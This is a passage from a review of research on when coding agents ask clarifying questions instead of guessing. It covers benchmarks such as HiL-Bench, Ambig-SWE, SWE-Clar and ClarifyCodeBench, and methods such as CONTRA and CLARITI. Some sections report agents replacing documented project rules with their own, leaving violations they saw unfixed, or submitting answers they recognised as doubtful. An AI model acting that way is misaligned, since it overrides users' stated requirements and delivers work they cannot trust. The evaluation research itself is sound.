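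The researchers built 64 tasks along these lines, 40 in software engineering and 24 in research. Each has five requirements, and the opening instruction covers at most two. The agent can discover the rest from code, records or experiments. The eight strongest models they tested, including GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, met more of the requirements when told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when told to carry it out literally. The gain on the first submission was 16 to 34 percentage points. A rule forbidding agents to assume anything would have prevented this gain.

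The same experiment shows that the inference is still unreliable. When the instruction was partial instead of complete, the share of tasks in which a model met all five requirements fell by 53 to 67 percentage points. Kimi K3's share, for example, fell from 75% to 22%. The researchers designed the tasks around missing and sometimes misleading information, so everyday requests should cause smaller drops. They also examined 100 failed attempts. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and defended it across submissions. In 21, the violation appeared when the agent ran the program, but the agent never fixed it. In another 10, the agent implemented the user's mistaken belief even though the project's records contradicted it.

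Neither Wu nor Liu and colleagues measured whether users prefer a default to a question, so that part of the defence is plausible but not something they tested. The defence also justifies only choosing without asking, and an agent can do that and still tell the user what it chose. A note such as "Sessions are kept in memory and end when the server restarts" takes a few seconds to read. It may be all the user needs if the choice is easy to change and the note arrives before the agent builds the next feature on top of it.

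### Why models might guess silently

Wu lists the question of why a model makes a particular assumption as unsolved. The explanations on offer are reasonable, but they remain conjectures.

One cause of silent assumptions is how developers train and test coding models. A typical benchmark supplies a specification that is meant to be complete, provides nobody to answer questions, and grades the code with tests. If the specification leaves something open, and the model's guess has a probability *p* of matching what the tests expect, then guessing has an expected score of *p* and stopping to ask scores zero. A model trained on such tasks would learn to guess even when *p* is small. It would also get the same score for a lucky guess as for a choice it could justify.

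Cuadron and Gupta's data show that this kind of scoring happens in practice. A model that re-examined doubtful failures attributed 795 of the 4,787 to hidden tests that were stricter than the written request or conflicted with it. Where a test was stricter, an agent passed only if it happened to guess what the human developers had done, even though the request allowed other choices. The researchers removed 14 further chains because the hidden tests depended on how the developers had implemented an earlier request. Removing such tasks makes a benchmark fairer, but it also removes situations that would show whether an agent notices a gap in the request.

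All of this evidence concerns scoring, not what training does to a model. To test the conjecture, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without a reward for raising open questions, and none of these studies did so.

Wu offers a different explanation. Software teams traditionally moved from requirements to design to code, and at each step somebody could notice an ambiguity. A model that turns a sentence directly into code skips those chances. But the missing steps may not be the whole problem, because when Liu and colleagues added a separate planning step for three models working from partial instructions, no model's success rate rose. The agents often stopped exploring too early, wrote a plan that covered only part of the task, and then carried it out.

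Sometimes the agent guesses because its instructions permit it, as in *SWE-Clar*. The instructions there also require the agent to identify anything unfinished before delivery, but not to list the details it chose. An agent can therefore follow them and still deliver a program that contains many silent assumptions.

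## How well agents recognise when to ask

Telling an agent to ask instead of guess helps only if it notices when there is something to ask. It can fail by continuing without asking about a choice that only the user could make, or by stopping to ask about something it could have looked up. An agent that never asks can't make the second mistake, and one that asks about everything will rarely make the first, so a fair score has to count both.

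### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

Question precision is the share of the agent's questions that were needed, and question recall is the share of the needed questions that the agent asked. In ordinary work nobody has a list of the needed questions. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, get around this by planting gaps in programming tasks and recording where they are. They then calculate:

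- Precision (*P*) = questions that target a planted gap ÷ all questions the agent asks
- Recall (*R*) = planted gaps that the agent's questions resolve ÷ all planted gaps
- Ask-F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to whichever is lower. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which each hit a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, and its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%, while the ordinary average of the two is 44%. If the agent had found the same four gaps with four questions, its Ask-F1 would be 89%.

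### HiL-Bench

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, released HiL-Bench in April 2026. Half of its 300 tasks come from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark and require changes to large codebases. The other half come from the BIRD benchmark and require a database query that answers a question written in plain English.

Annotators removed, contradicted or made ambiguous three to five pieces of information in each task, creating 1,131 gaps in total. In 42% of the gaps, a required value is missing. For example, one task is to count "quick pit stops", with no time limit for what counts as quick. Another 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a query about "countries in the Middle East", a region that people define differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions. In one task, the program has to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security flaw and also preserve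 every rating.

The agent can explore the project, run commands and ask questions of a human simulated by a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model has a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, the model returns the stored answer, and otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It also rejects questions that are too broad and resolves at most one gap per question. According to human labels, 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones.

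Trinh and colleagues ran four models with all the answers supplied at the start, then again with those answers missing and the simulated human available. An agent passed a task if at least one of its three attempts was correct.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
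| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| **Software engineering** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

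Every model's pass rate fell by more than 50 percentage points, but this makes their questioning look worse than it was, because an agent has to close every gap in a task to pass. If Opus 4.6 had a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps independently, it would find all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to its actual pass rate of 39% on database queries. Recall is therefore a better measure of how often an agent notices a gap, and it ranged from 14% to 61%.

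Every model found less than 40% of the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models can fill almost any gap in a codebase with a plausible default from general engineering practice, whereas an undefined business term in a database question is easier to notice. Asking more often didn't make up for this. Opus 4.6 asked the most questions on software tasks, averaging 4.7, but only about a quarter of them addressed a gap. GPT-5.3 Codex averaged 1.5 questions, and more than half of them addressed a gap.

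### Why agents missed the gaps

Trinh and colleagues had another model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly failed by acting on a wrong belief. When a task asked for mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. In another task, it built its query around a column that, according to the business notes, did not exist in the production database. Access to the simulated human barely changed this pattern, since the models rarely recognised a need to ask.

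Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that something was wrong and submitted an answer anyway. The paper's figure for this, 45%, is nine out of 20 failures on database queries in which the agent pursued the wrong goal or made something up. Those runs gave the agent nobody to ask. When it could ask, the count was eight out of 20. The sample is small, but the behaviour matters for the protocol because the agent notices a decision point and builds without pausing to ask.

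Gemini 3.1 Pro responded most to having a simulated human to ask. Without one, 56% of its tool-use failures on database tasks came from exploring at length and never taking the decisive action. With one, the share fell to 18%, but most of the remaining failures were actions with the wrong details. Gemini did not improve in this way on software tasks.

These patterns can change considerably with a single release, which casts doubt on Trinh and colleagues' description of them as stable traits of each model family. In their own results across both kinds of task, GPT-5.4 found 25% of the gaps and GPT-5.5 found 53%, both with 53% precision.

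The researchers also tested how much agents depend on exploring before they ask. They gave Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and access to the simulated human, but no way to inspect the database, read the business notes or run a query. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the description. The result covers one model and one kind of task, and the annotators had deliberately planted gaps that emerge during the work. Still, it agrees with Wu's finding that questions written before coding poorly predict what a model will assume.

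### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether rewarding a model for useful questions would teach it to ask better ones. They trained one version of Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. They held back 30 more tasks of each kind for testing.

The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it received a bonus equal to the share of gaps it had found. Training used these rewards instead of Ask-F1 itself because one score at the end of a long task gives a model little to learn from.

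Precision, recall and pass rates all rose on the held-back tasks. Training only on database queries also improved the questions the model asked on software tasks, and vice versa. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone.

A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the model may have learned to expect gaps, because every training task contained at least three and a human who could fill them. That habit would carry over from one kind of task to the other just as a real skill would. Running the trained model on tasks with no gaps, where it should ask nothing, would help separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this test.

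The reward also penalises wasted questions only lightly. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 immediately and adds 0.25 to the final bonus, so asking raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap exceeds about 15%. A developer might prefer a larger penalty, since at that threshold about 85% of the questions they answer would be wasted. The experiment shows that rewarding questions can improve them, which supports the idea that training affects how often agents guess. It doesn't show whether ordinary training discouraged asking in the first place.

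### Later scores

GPT-5.5 scores highest of the ten models in the newest version of the HiL-Bench paper, with a pass rate of 29% and an Ask-F1 of 53%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 27% and 42%. These results may not carry over to other tests. In *CONTRA* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 reached 59% precision but only 15% recall when prompted directly.

Models released since then do much better. In early December 2026, the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Grok 4.7 at 76.0%, GPT-6.1 Terra at 68.0%, GPT-6 Astra at 65.3%, Gemini 4 Argon at 62.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.0%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the top three are effectively tied. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertises that the model, released in October, asks for clarification when needed.

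These scores appear to be pass rates, not Ask-F1, because those for GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 nearly match their pass rates in the paper. Scores for other older models differ from the paper without explanation. Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, and GPT-5.5 scores 40% and 29%. Comparing models within the leaderboard is safer, and the best score there is about twice that of Opus 4.6. Under the same rough assumptions as before, an agent would need to find about 80% of the gaps to pass 80% of tasks.

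Some of that gain may come from familiarity with the tasks. Scale has published 200 of the 300, so newer models could have been trained on them, and the paper explains how to train a model on similar tasks. Pass rates also don't show how many questions an agent asked, so one that asked fifty per task could lead the table.

Ask-F1 gives precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) equal weight, which may not suit software. Missing a necessary question can cause days of rework, while a needless one takes the user only a moment to answer. A common variant, F2, equal to 5*PR* ÷ (4*P* + *R*), treats recall as twice as important. In the paper, Kimi K2.6 has 62% precision and 29% recall, while GLM-5.1 has 23% precision and 42% recall. Kimi scores higher on Ask-F1 (40% to 30%), but GLM scores higher on F2 (36% to 32%) and also passed more tasks (21% to 15%). A team could reasonably choose either model, depending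 on whether it is more concerned about interruptions or rework.

### Knowing when not to ask

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so the benchmark can't test whether an agent recognises when no questions are needed. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, did test this. It took 500 GitHub issues (written reports of bugs or requests for changes) that human reviewers had judged complete, and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one as a vaguer summary. An agent received either the original or the summary, and the researchers recorded whether it contacted the user within the first three turns. The neutral instructions mentioned that the agent could ask questions, and the strongest version told it that asking was critical to success.

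| Model | Asked about incomplete issues (neutral) | Asked about complete issues (neutral) | Asked about incomplete issues (strong) | Asked about complete issues (strong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
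| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 asked about most of the incomplete issues but almost none of the complete ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, although its programming ability was close to Sonnet 4's. The incomplete issues were summaries, much shorter and vaguer than the originals, which should have made them easy to spot. Strong encouragement to ask made Llama ask about almost everything but made DeepSeek-V2 nearly stop asking. A line such as "ask if anything is unclear" in a team's instructions could therefore have opposite effects on two models.

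In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to talk to the user about the incomplete issues. The agents resolved up to 74% more issues than they did without contact. Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on complete issues, and Llama reached 54%. Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but they obtained similar amounts of information. Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked only for what it could not find there. Qwen asked immediately, and some of its questions were about details already in the code. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that a user was unlikely to know.

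All six models are now old. The leaderboard suggests that newer ones find more gaps in requests, but it doesn't show whether they also avoid asking questions when a request is complete.

### Asking under instructions, and working over several turns

Two benchmarks from October 2026 cover newer models, though neither tests whether an agent notices a gap unprompted. In *SWE-Clar*, the agent acts as a freelancer on 100 tasks derived from Upwork jobs that each paid at least $4,000. It can ask a simulated client as many questions as it chooses, then builds the software without further contact. The agent is instructed to clarify the important details, and there is no penalty for extra questions.

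GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering software that passed every test in 67% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 followed with 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60%, while GLM-5.3 Flash came last of the nine models with 39%. A copy of each agent also answered questions about what the client wanted, and GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these.

GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it received the complete requirements at the start. GLM-5.3 Flash completed 5%, 39% and 71% under the same conditions. Asking questions therefore produced between half and two thirds of the improvement that complete requirements did. Depending on the model, agents still misunderstood 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained.

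*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests eleven agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks, each a conversation of up to eight turns. After each turn, the benchmark runs the tests, and a simulated developer answers the agent's question or describes what is still wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 fixed the most bugs in the first turn, 31.9%. GPT-6 Astra fixed only 12.5% in the first turn but 81.9% by the eighth, more than any other agent. Because the developer volunteers information whether or not the agent asks, these figures don't separate how well an agent asks questions from how well it uses feedback. The speed score, however, counts a turn in which the agent changes no code as half a turn, so a question counts half as much against the agent as a failed fix.

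### Simulated people

All four benchmarks simulate the human with a language model, and studies of customer-service agents give reason to distrust such simulations. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the behaviour of 31 simulated users with that of 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users were too cooperative, gave complete information early and lacked real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they quietly changed course where a person would have objected. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7. Agents succeeded more often with simulated users than with real ones.

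An agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of retail tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Simulations overestimated the agent's success with real users on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones.

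HiL-Bench avoids some of these problems by returning stored answers, so its simulated human cannot ramble or give hints by accident. But that simulated human also knows the answer to every needed question, never changes its mind and never tires of being asked. Ambig-SWE's simulated user, by contrast, can reply that it doesn't have the information. SWE-Clar uses a supervisor model to check each of the simulated client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it, but a real client's replies would not be checked this way.

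*UserSWE* comes closest to simulating a fallible user. Wu and colleagues modelled its simulated developer on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant. Users opened with a clear description of the problem and a correct idea of its cause in only 19% of the sessions that changed code, so the simulated developer can be vague or confidently blame the wrong part of the program. When the researchers replaced it with one who was always clear and correct, three of the four agents scored higher, with GPT-6 Astra gaining most, and Kimi K3 scored slightly lower. Benchmarks with ideal users therefore probably overstate how well most agents collaborate, by amounts that vary between agents.

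### Planted gaps and real design choices

HiL-Bench's selection rules also limit what its results can show about architecture. Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers. These rules guarantee a large difference in pass rates between never asking and having all the answers. They also exclude tasks where an agent could fill in the missing information by luck or with a common default, such as retrying a failed connection three times.

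Many design choices have only two or three serious options. For example, the category list in Leth's app could go in the settings or in the data model. If a task contained three choices like that, an agent guessing at random would get all of them right in one attempt out of eight, so the task would fail the 5% rule. The planted gaps are more often exact values that nobody could guess, such as a timeout in milliseconds.

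Each gap in HiL-Bench must also have a single correct answer, recorded in advance. This makes scoring possible, but a person deciding where to store categories may not have an answer until someone explains what happens on a second device. The agent in the benchmark only has to ask for the missing fact, not set out alternatives and their consequences for the human to weigh. A high score is therefore evidence about the first step of the protocol, but little evidence about the second.

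The list of planted gaps also distorts precision, because an agent that asks about a real problem the annotators missed gets the reply "irrelevant question" and a lower score. All gaps on the list count equally, so finding an unstated error-message format adds as much to the score as finding an unstated rule about who may read a customer's orders.

It is unclear whether agents would do better or worse on real design choices. The gaps planted in benchmark tasks prevent the agent from finishing correctly, and many surface as it works. Storing the categories in settings would have caused no such trouble, so recall on choices of that kind could well be lower. But users can accept many of an agent's defaults, so a missed question in real work will often do less harm than in a benchmark where every miss fails the task.

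## Methods for choosing which questions to ask

Most of the agents in these tests decided when to ask using only their own judgment and a line or two of instructions. Researchers have tried three kinds of method to improve on this. Some prompt the model, or a second model, to judge how uncertain the request is. Others write programs based on different answers to a question, then run them to see whether they behave differently. The rest train a model by rewarding useful questions.

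### Prompting for uncertainty

The simplest method is to have the model put a number on its uncertainty. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts the model to rate the request from 0 to 1 before acting. A 0 means only one solution is correct, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. If the rating reaches a set threshold, the agent has to ask.

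The agent reports its confidence in its own action separately from its rating of how clear the request is. The distinction matters because an agent that doesn't know which file contains a bug should search for it, while an agent that doesn't know what the user wants may have to ask. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) makes the same separation for agents that call tools. Neither number helps with a choice the agent has overlooked, since the agent will rate that request as clear.

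*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divides the work between two agents. The main agent explores the project and edits the code, while an intent agent reads the record of that work and looks for missing information. Edwards and Schuster tested the pair on vaguer versions of the GitHub issues in SWE-bench Verified, the collection that Ambig-SWE also used. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4% of the issues, while a single agent that could also ask questions resolved 61.2%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the paper, the agent resolved 54.8% when it could not ask and 70.4% when it received the complete issue, one percentage point more than the pair resolved from the vaguer versions.

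The timing of the questions may explain part of the gain. According to the blog post, the single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the task, when it had probably already built something on a guess. The pair asked 85% of theirs in the early and middle stages. Asking more often made no difference. Kimi K2.6 and Sonnet 4.5 both resolved 69.4% of the issues, although Kimi asked questions on 87% of them, with an average of 8.7 questions each, and Sonnet asked on 69%, with three questions each.

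### ClarifyCodeBench

*ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 419 tasks for comparing different kinds of method. The tasks come from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems with hidden tests. Two PhD students deleted one to three pieces of information from each problem. For each deletion, they wrote down the question that would recover the information, along with its answer. In one task, the program has to output "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B.

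At each turn, the model either asks one question or writes the program. GPT-4o judges whether the question matches one on the list, and its judgments agreed closely with human ones in a sample. If it does, the model receives the answer. Otherwise, the model receives a reply that nothing is ambiguous on that point.

The six models that Fang and colleagues tested are now old, and all but Gemini 2.5 Flash asked fewer questions on average than the tasks required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 questions per task without extended reasoning and 0.24 with it. On tasks with two gaps, the best model asked about both only 8% of the time. Models asked about missing units and decimal places fairly often, but hardly ever about how to break ties. A missing unit is easy to see in the request, but a missing rule for ties only becomes a problem once two items have the same score. Some of these categories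 are probably very small, since three models got exactly 66.7% on units and 100% on decimal places.

The benchmark's own score, the turn-discounted key question rate (TKQR), rewards an agent for asking needed questions early. A needed question earns 1 ÷ log₂(*i* + 1) at turn *i*, which is 1 at the first turn, 0.63 at the second and 0.5 at the third. TKQR divides the agent's total by the most it could have earned in the number of turns it took. An agent that asks one needed question about a task with three gaps, and then stops, therefore gets a perfect score. F1 doesn't have this flaw, because every missed question lowers it.

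Some of the gaps may not be real. In one of the paper's examples, the students deleted a sentence saying that a stack of cards always has at least one card when the program removes one. But the remaining text says that the stack starts with 100 cards and that there are at most 100 operations, so there is always a card to remove. The model that failed this task started with an empty stack, which contradicts the remaining text. A careful agent would have had no reason to ask, but the benchmark would count not asking as a missed question.

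### ClarifyGPT: looking for disagreement

A model that writes several programs from one request may interpret the request differently each time. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, used this to detect ambiguity:

1. A model writes some test inputs, and a simple program creates many more by making small changes, such as adding 1 to a number.
2. The model writes several programs from the same request.
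3. ClarifyGPT runs them all on the same inputs. If every output matches, it treats the request as clear and returns one of the programs.
4. If the outputs differ, it groups the programs by their behaviour and shows the model one from each group. The model works out why they differ and writes questions for the user.

ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems as ambiguous, and ten people answered its questions. The share of problems that GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. This probably overstates the benefit, because the participants could see test cases with the expected outputs when they answered, which a real user would not have.

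ClarifyGPT also treats disagreement between programs as a sign of ambiguity, but a bug can also cause it. Suppose a request is clear and each program has a 10% chance of a bug that affects the outputs. With five programs, at least one will have such a bug 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵), and ClarifyGPT will ask an unnecessary question. When *CONTRA* later tested the method on ClarifyCodeBench with four newer models, only 17% of its questions were needed.

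Agreement among solutions can also mislead. ClarifyGPT would not have asked about zero-cost requests, because all six builds of UT Austin's rate limiter admitted them. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) has a related weakness. It samples possible solutions and picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which measures how well the answer would narrow them down. If eight solutions are equally likely, a question that splits them four and four has an expected gain of one bit, and one that splits them seven and one has an expected gain of 0.54 bits. A question about a behavior that all eight share has an expected gain of zero.

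### CONTRA: testing one question at a time

*CONTRA* (October 2026) starts with a question, writes programs for two possible answers, and checks whether the programs behave differently. This reverses the order of methods that write programs first and then look for a question that explains their differences. *CONTRA* requires no training and has three stages.

**Question discovery.** The model proposes as many questions as it can over several rounds. In each round, it generates some questions from the request alone and others from the request and the existing list, then merges duplicates. Discovery ends when two rounds in a row add no new questions, or at a fixed limit. For each question, the model writes two plausible answers as additions to the request. Both answers must be compatible with the request and differ only in how they answer the question.

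**Question qualification.** Each question has to pass three checks. In the relevance check, the model judges whether the question concerns the program's required behaviour and whether the two answers specify different behaviour. In the resolution check, it judges whether the request already contains the answer. The model can reject a question as already answered only if it quotes text that supports one answer and rules out the other.

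The last check runs code. For each answer, the model independently writes three programs. It also writes at least seven inputs that are valid under both answers, and all six programs run on all of them. Call the answers *A* and *B*, and let *x* be one of the inputs:

- *o*_A(*x*) is the output that at least two of the three programs for answer *A* give on input *x*. If no two agree, it is undefined. *o*_B(*x*) is the same for answer *B*.
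- The question passes if, for at least one input *x*, both *o*_A(*x*) and *o*_B(*x*) are defined and *o*_A(*x*) ≠ *o*_B(*x*).

The "square of A + B" task shows how this works. The question is whether to square the sum or only the first number. On the input 2 and 3, the six programs might give these outputs:

| Answer | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Stable output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square the sum: (A + B)² | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
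| Square only A: A² + B | 7 | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The last program has a bug and squares both numbers, but the other two form the majority. The stable outputs, 25 and 7, differ, so the question passes. If the question had been whether to calculate the square by multiplication or with Python's power operator, every correct program would have printed 25, and the question would have failed.

For a bug to create a false difference, two programs for the same answer have to make the same mistake. If each program has a 10% chance of a bug, as before, at least one of the answers will have two or more faulty programs about 6% of the time, and those programs would also have to agree on a wrong output. The real risk is higher because programs written by one model tend to share mistakes, but it should still be much lower than with ClarifyGPT. Forcing the programs to follow different answers also avoids false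 agreement. If discovery proposed the question about zero-cost requests, three programs would admit them and three would reject them, whichever behavior the model favors.

**Adaptive selection.** One answer can make other questions unnecessary. Before each turn, the model therefore rereads the request, the conversation and the remaining questions, then either picks the next question or stops asking. In the experiments, it could ask at most five questions.

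### How well CONTRA works

The experiments used the 419 incomplete tasks and 80 complete ones, where any question counts as wasted. These are the averages across GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41.61% | 19.28% | 25.30% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 33.02% | 23.60% | 27.32% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.59% | 28.29% | 20.37% |
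| CONTRA | 45.42% | 38.01% | 41.20% |

CONTRA had the highest F1 with every model, ranging from 35% with GPT-5-mini to 50% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zheng Fang of Peking University is the first author of both CONTRA and the benchmark, so a test on another group's tasks would be stronger evidence.

Ask-or-Assume beat direct prompting by only two points here, although a second agent had helped a great deal on GitHub issues. One likely reason is that these short problems have no codebase, so the intent agent has no record of exploration and failed attempts. Without that record, it has little information that the main agent lacks.

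With GPT-5-mini, *CONTRA* also reports what happens when each component is left out:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.20% | 34.56% | 35.36% |
| Without the relevance check | 31.27% | 33.91% | 32.54% |
| Without the resolution check | 26.46% | 32.40% | 29.13% |
| Without running programs | 28.04% | 38.88% | 32.58% |
| Without adaptive selection | 20.96% | 36.72% | 26.69% |

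Running programs is the most original part of the method, but it adds less than three points to F1. Adaptive selection adds almost nine and checking whether the request already answers the question adds six, and both use ordinary prompts. Running programs also reduces recall, because it removes some needed questions along with the bad ones. On F2, which gives more weight to recall, the version that doesn't run programs scores slightly higher than the full method (36% to 35%). A team that worries more about rework than interruptions might leave this step out.

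The check also takes the most computation, since every question that reaches it requires six programs. A faster version, CONTRA-Flash, picks a question before checking it, so it never checks questions it wouldn't have asked. This cuts the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 barely changed for three of the models but fell from 50% to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

CONTRA also did better than two existing harnesses running the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. Its F1 was 19.9%, compared with 9.6% for Claude Code and 10.6% for the open-source OpenHands. CONTRA found 21% of the gaps and Claude Code found 6%, with similar precision. Both asked needless questions on about 5% of the tasks that had no gaps, while OpenHands did so on about 33%. The harness affects how often an agent asks, but so does the model. With this small model, CONTRA still missed four out of five gaps, and four out of five of its questions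 were unnecessary.

Better questions did not lead to many more correct programs. With GPT-5.5, CONTRA raised F1 from 24% to 42% compared with direct prompting, but the share of incomplete tasks solved rose only from 62.5% to 64.6%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, that share rose from 56.1% to 57.3%. Differences this small could be chance. The models may have guessed many of the missing details correctly. They may also have seen the original problems in training, a risk that Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

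### Training with rewards

Reward methods try to train the model to judge which questions to ask, so that it doesn't need a separate procedure for choosing them at run time. Deciding what to reward is difficult. When Trinh and colleagues trained a model on HiL-Bench tasks, they gave the same reward for every question that addressed a gap, however much the answer mattered.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) give more reward for information that affects whether the agent succeeds. They sorted the contents of GitHub issues into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. They then removed some categories from issues and tested whether an agent could still fix the bug without asking questions. Removing information cut its success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 cases. They estimated each category's contribution using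 Shapley values, which divide credit for an outcome among several factors. Error information had the highest estimated value, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and they treat the ranking as a trend.

A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the answer appears in the original, complete issue. "Share the stack trace" (the list of function calls that led to a crash) is usually answerable, while a question about the order in which internal components run usually isn't. Their reward combines four scores for each set of questions:

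- Non-redundancy = 1 − (questions the shortened issue already answers ÷ all questions)
- Diversity = 1 − (generic or repetitive questions ÷ all questions)
- Answerability = answerable questions ÷ all questions
- Relevance = the average weight of the categories the questions ask about

The final reward is the average of the four scores, but a set of questions that fails one stage earns nothing and doesn't move on to the next. The redundancy check comes first because a model could otherwise score well on answerability by asking for facts the issue already states.

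Vijayvargiya and colleagues used this reward to train CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that only writes questions. A separate agent fixed the bug. They tested it on 250 shortened issues, with simulated answers taken from the complete issue:

| Source of questions | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
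| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None needed (complete issue) | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI matched GPT-5, a much larger model, with 41% fewer questions. Success fell to 32.0% when the researchers removed relevance from the reward, and to 24.4% when they removed answerability, which is barely better than asking no questions. They conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by filling the agent's context with useless text, but their own figures make this doubtful. An earlier version of the model, before training with rewards, had slightly higher answerability than the finished one (38% versus 37%) but fixed only 24.2% of the issues. It asked half as many questions, so the number of useful answers probably matters as well as the share of questions that can be answered.

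The weights are also a poor fit for the human-as-architect protocol. A question about error information has a weight of 0.34, while one about expected behaviour has a weight of 0.105. That makes sense for fixing bugs, where the user has seen the failure and the agent hasn't. But when an agent builds something new, most of what it needs to ask about is expected behaviour. Training moved CLARITI away from such questions, which made up 17% of those it asked, compared with 22% of GPT-5's. Training an agent for design work would require measuring the weights again on design tasks. CLARITI also asks all its questions before work begins, so it can't raise a conflict that the agent discovers halfway through.

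*Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou et al., 2025) bases the agent's reward partly on how much effort its questions require from the user. A simulated user classifies each question by effort. The user's full description already answers a low-effort question. A medium-effort question makes the user think and then reply that they don't know. A high-effort question requires the user to read documentation or inspect code. The agent earns 0.05 if all its questions are low-effort, and loses 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. These amounts are added to a task score of at most 1 and a smaller reward for respecting the user's stated preferences, such as asking questions only at the start.

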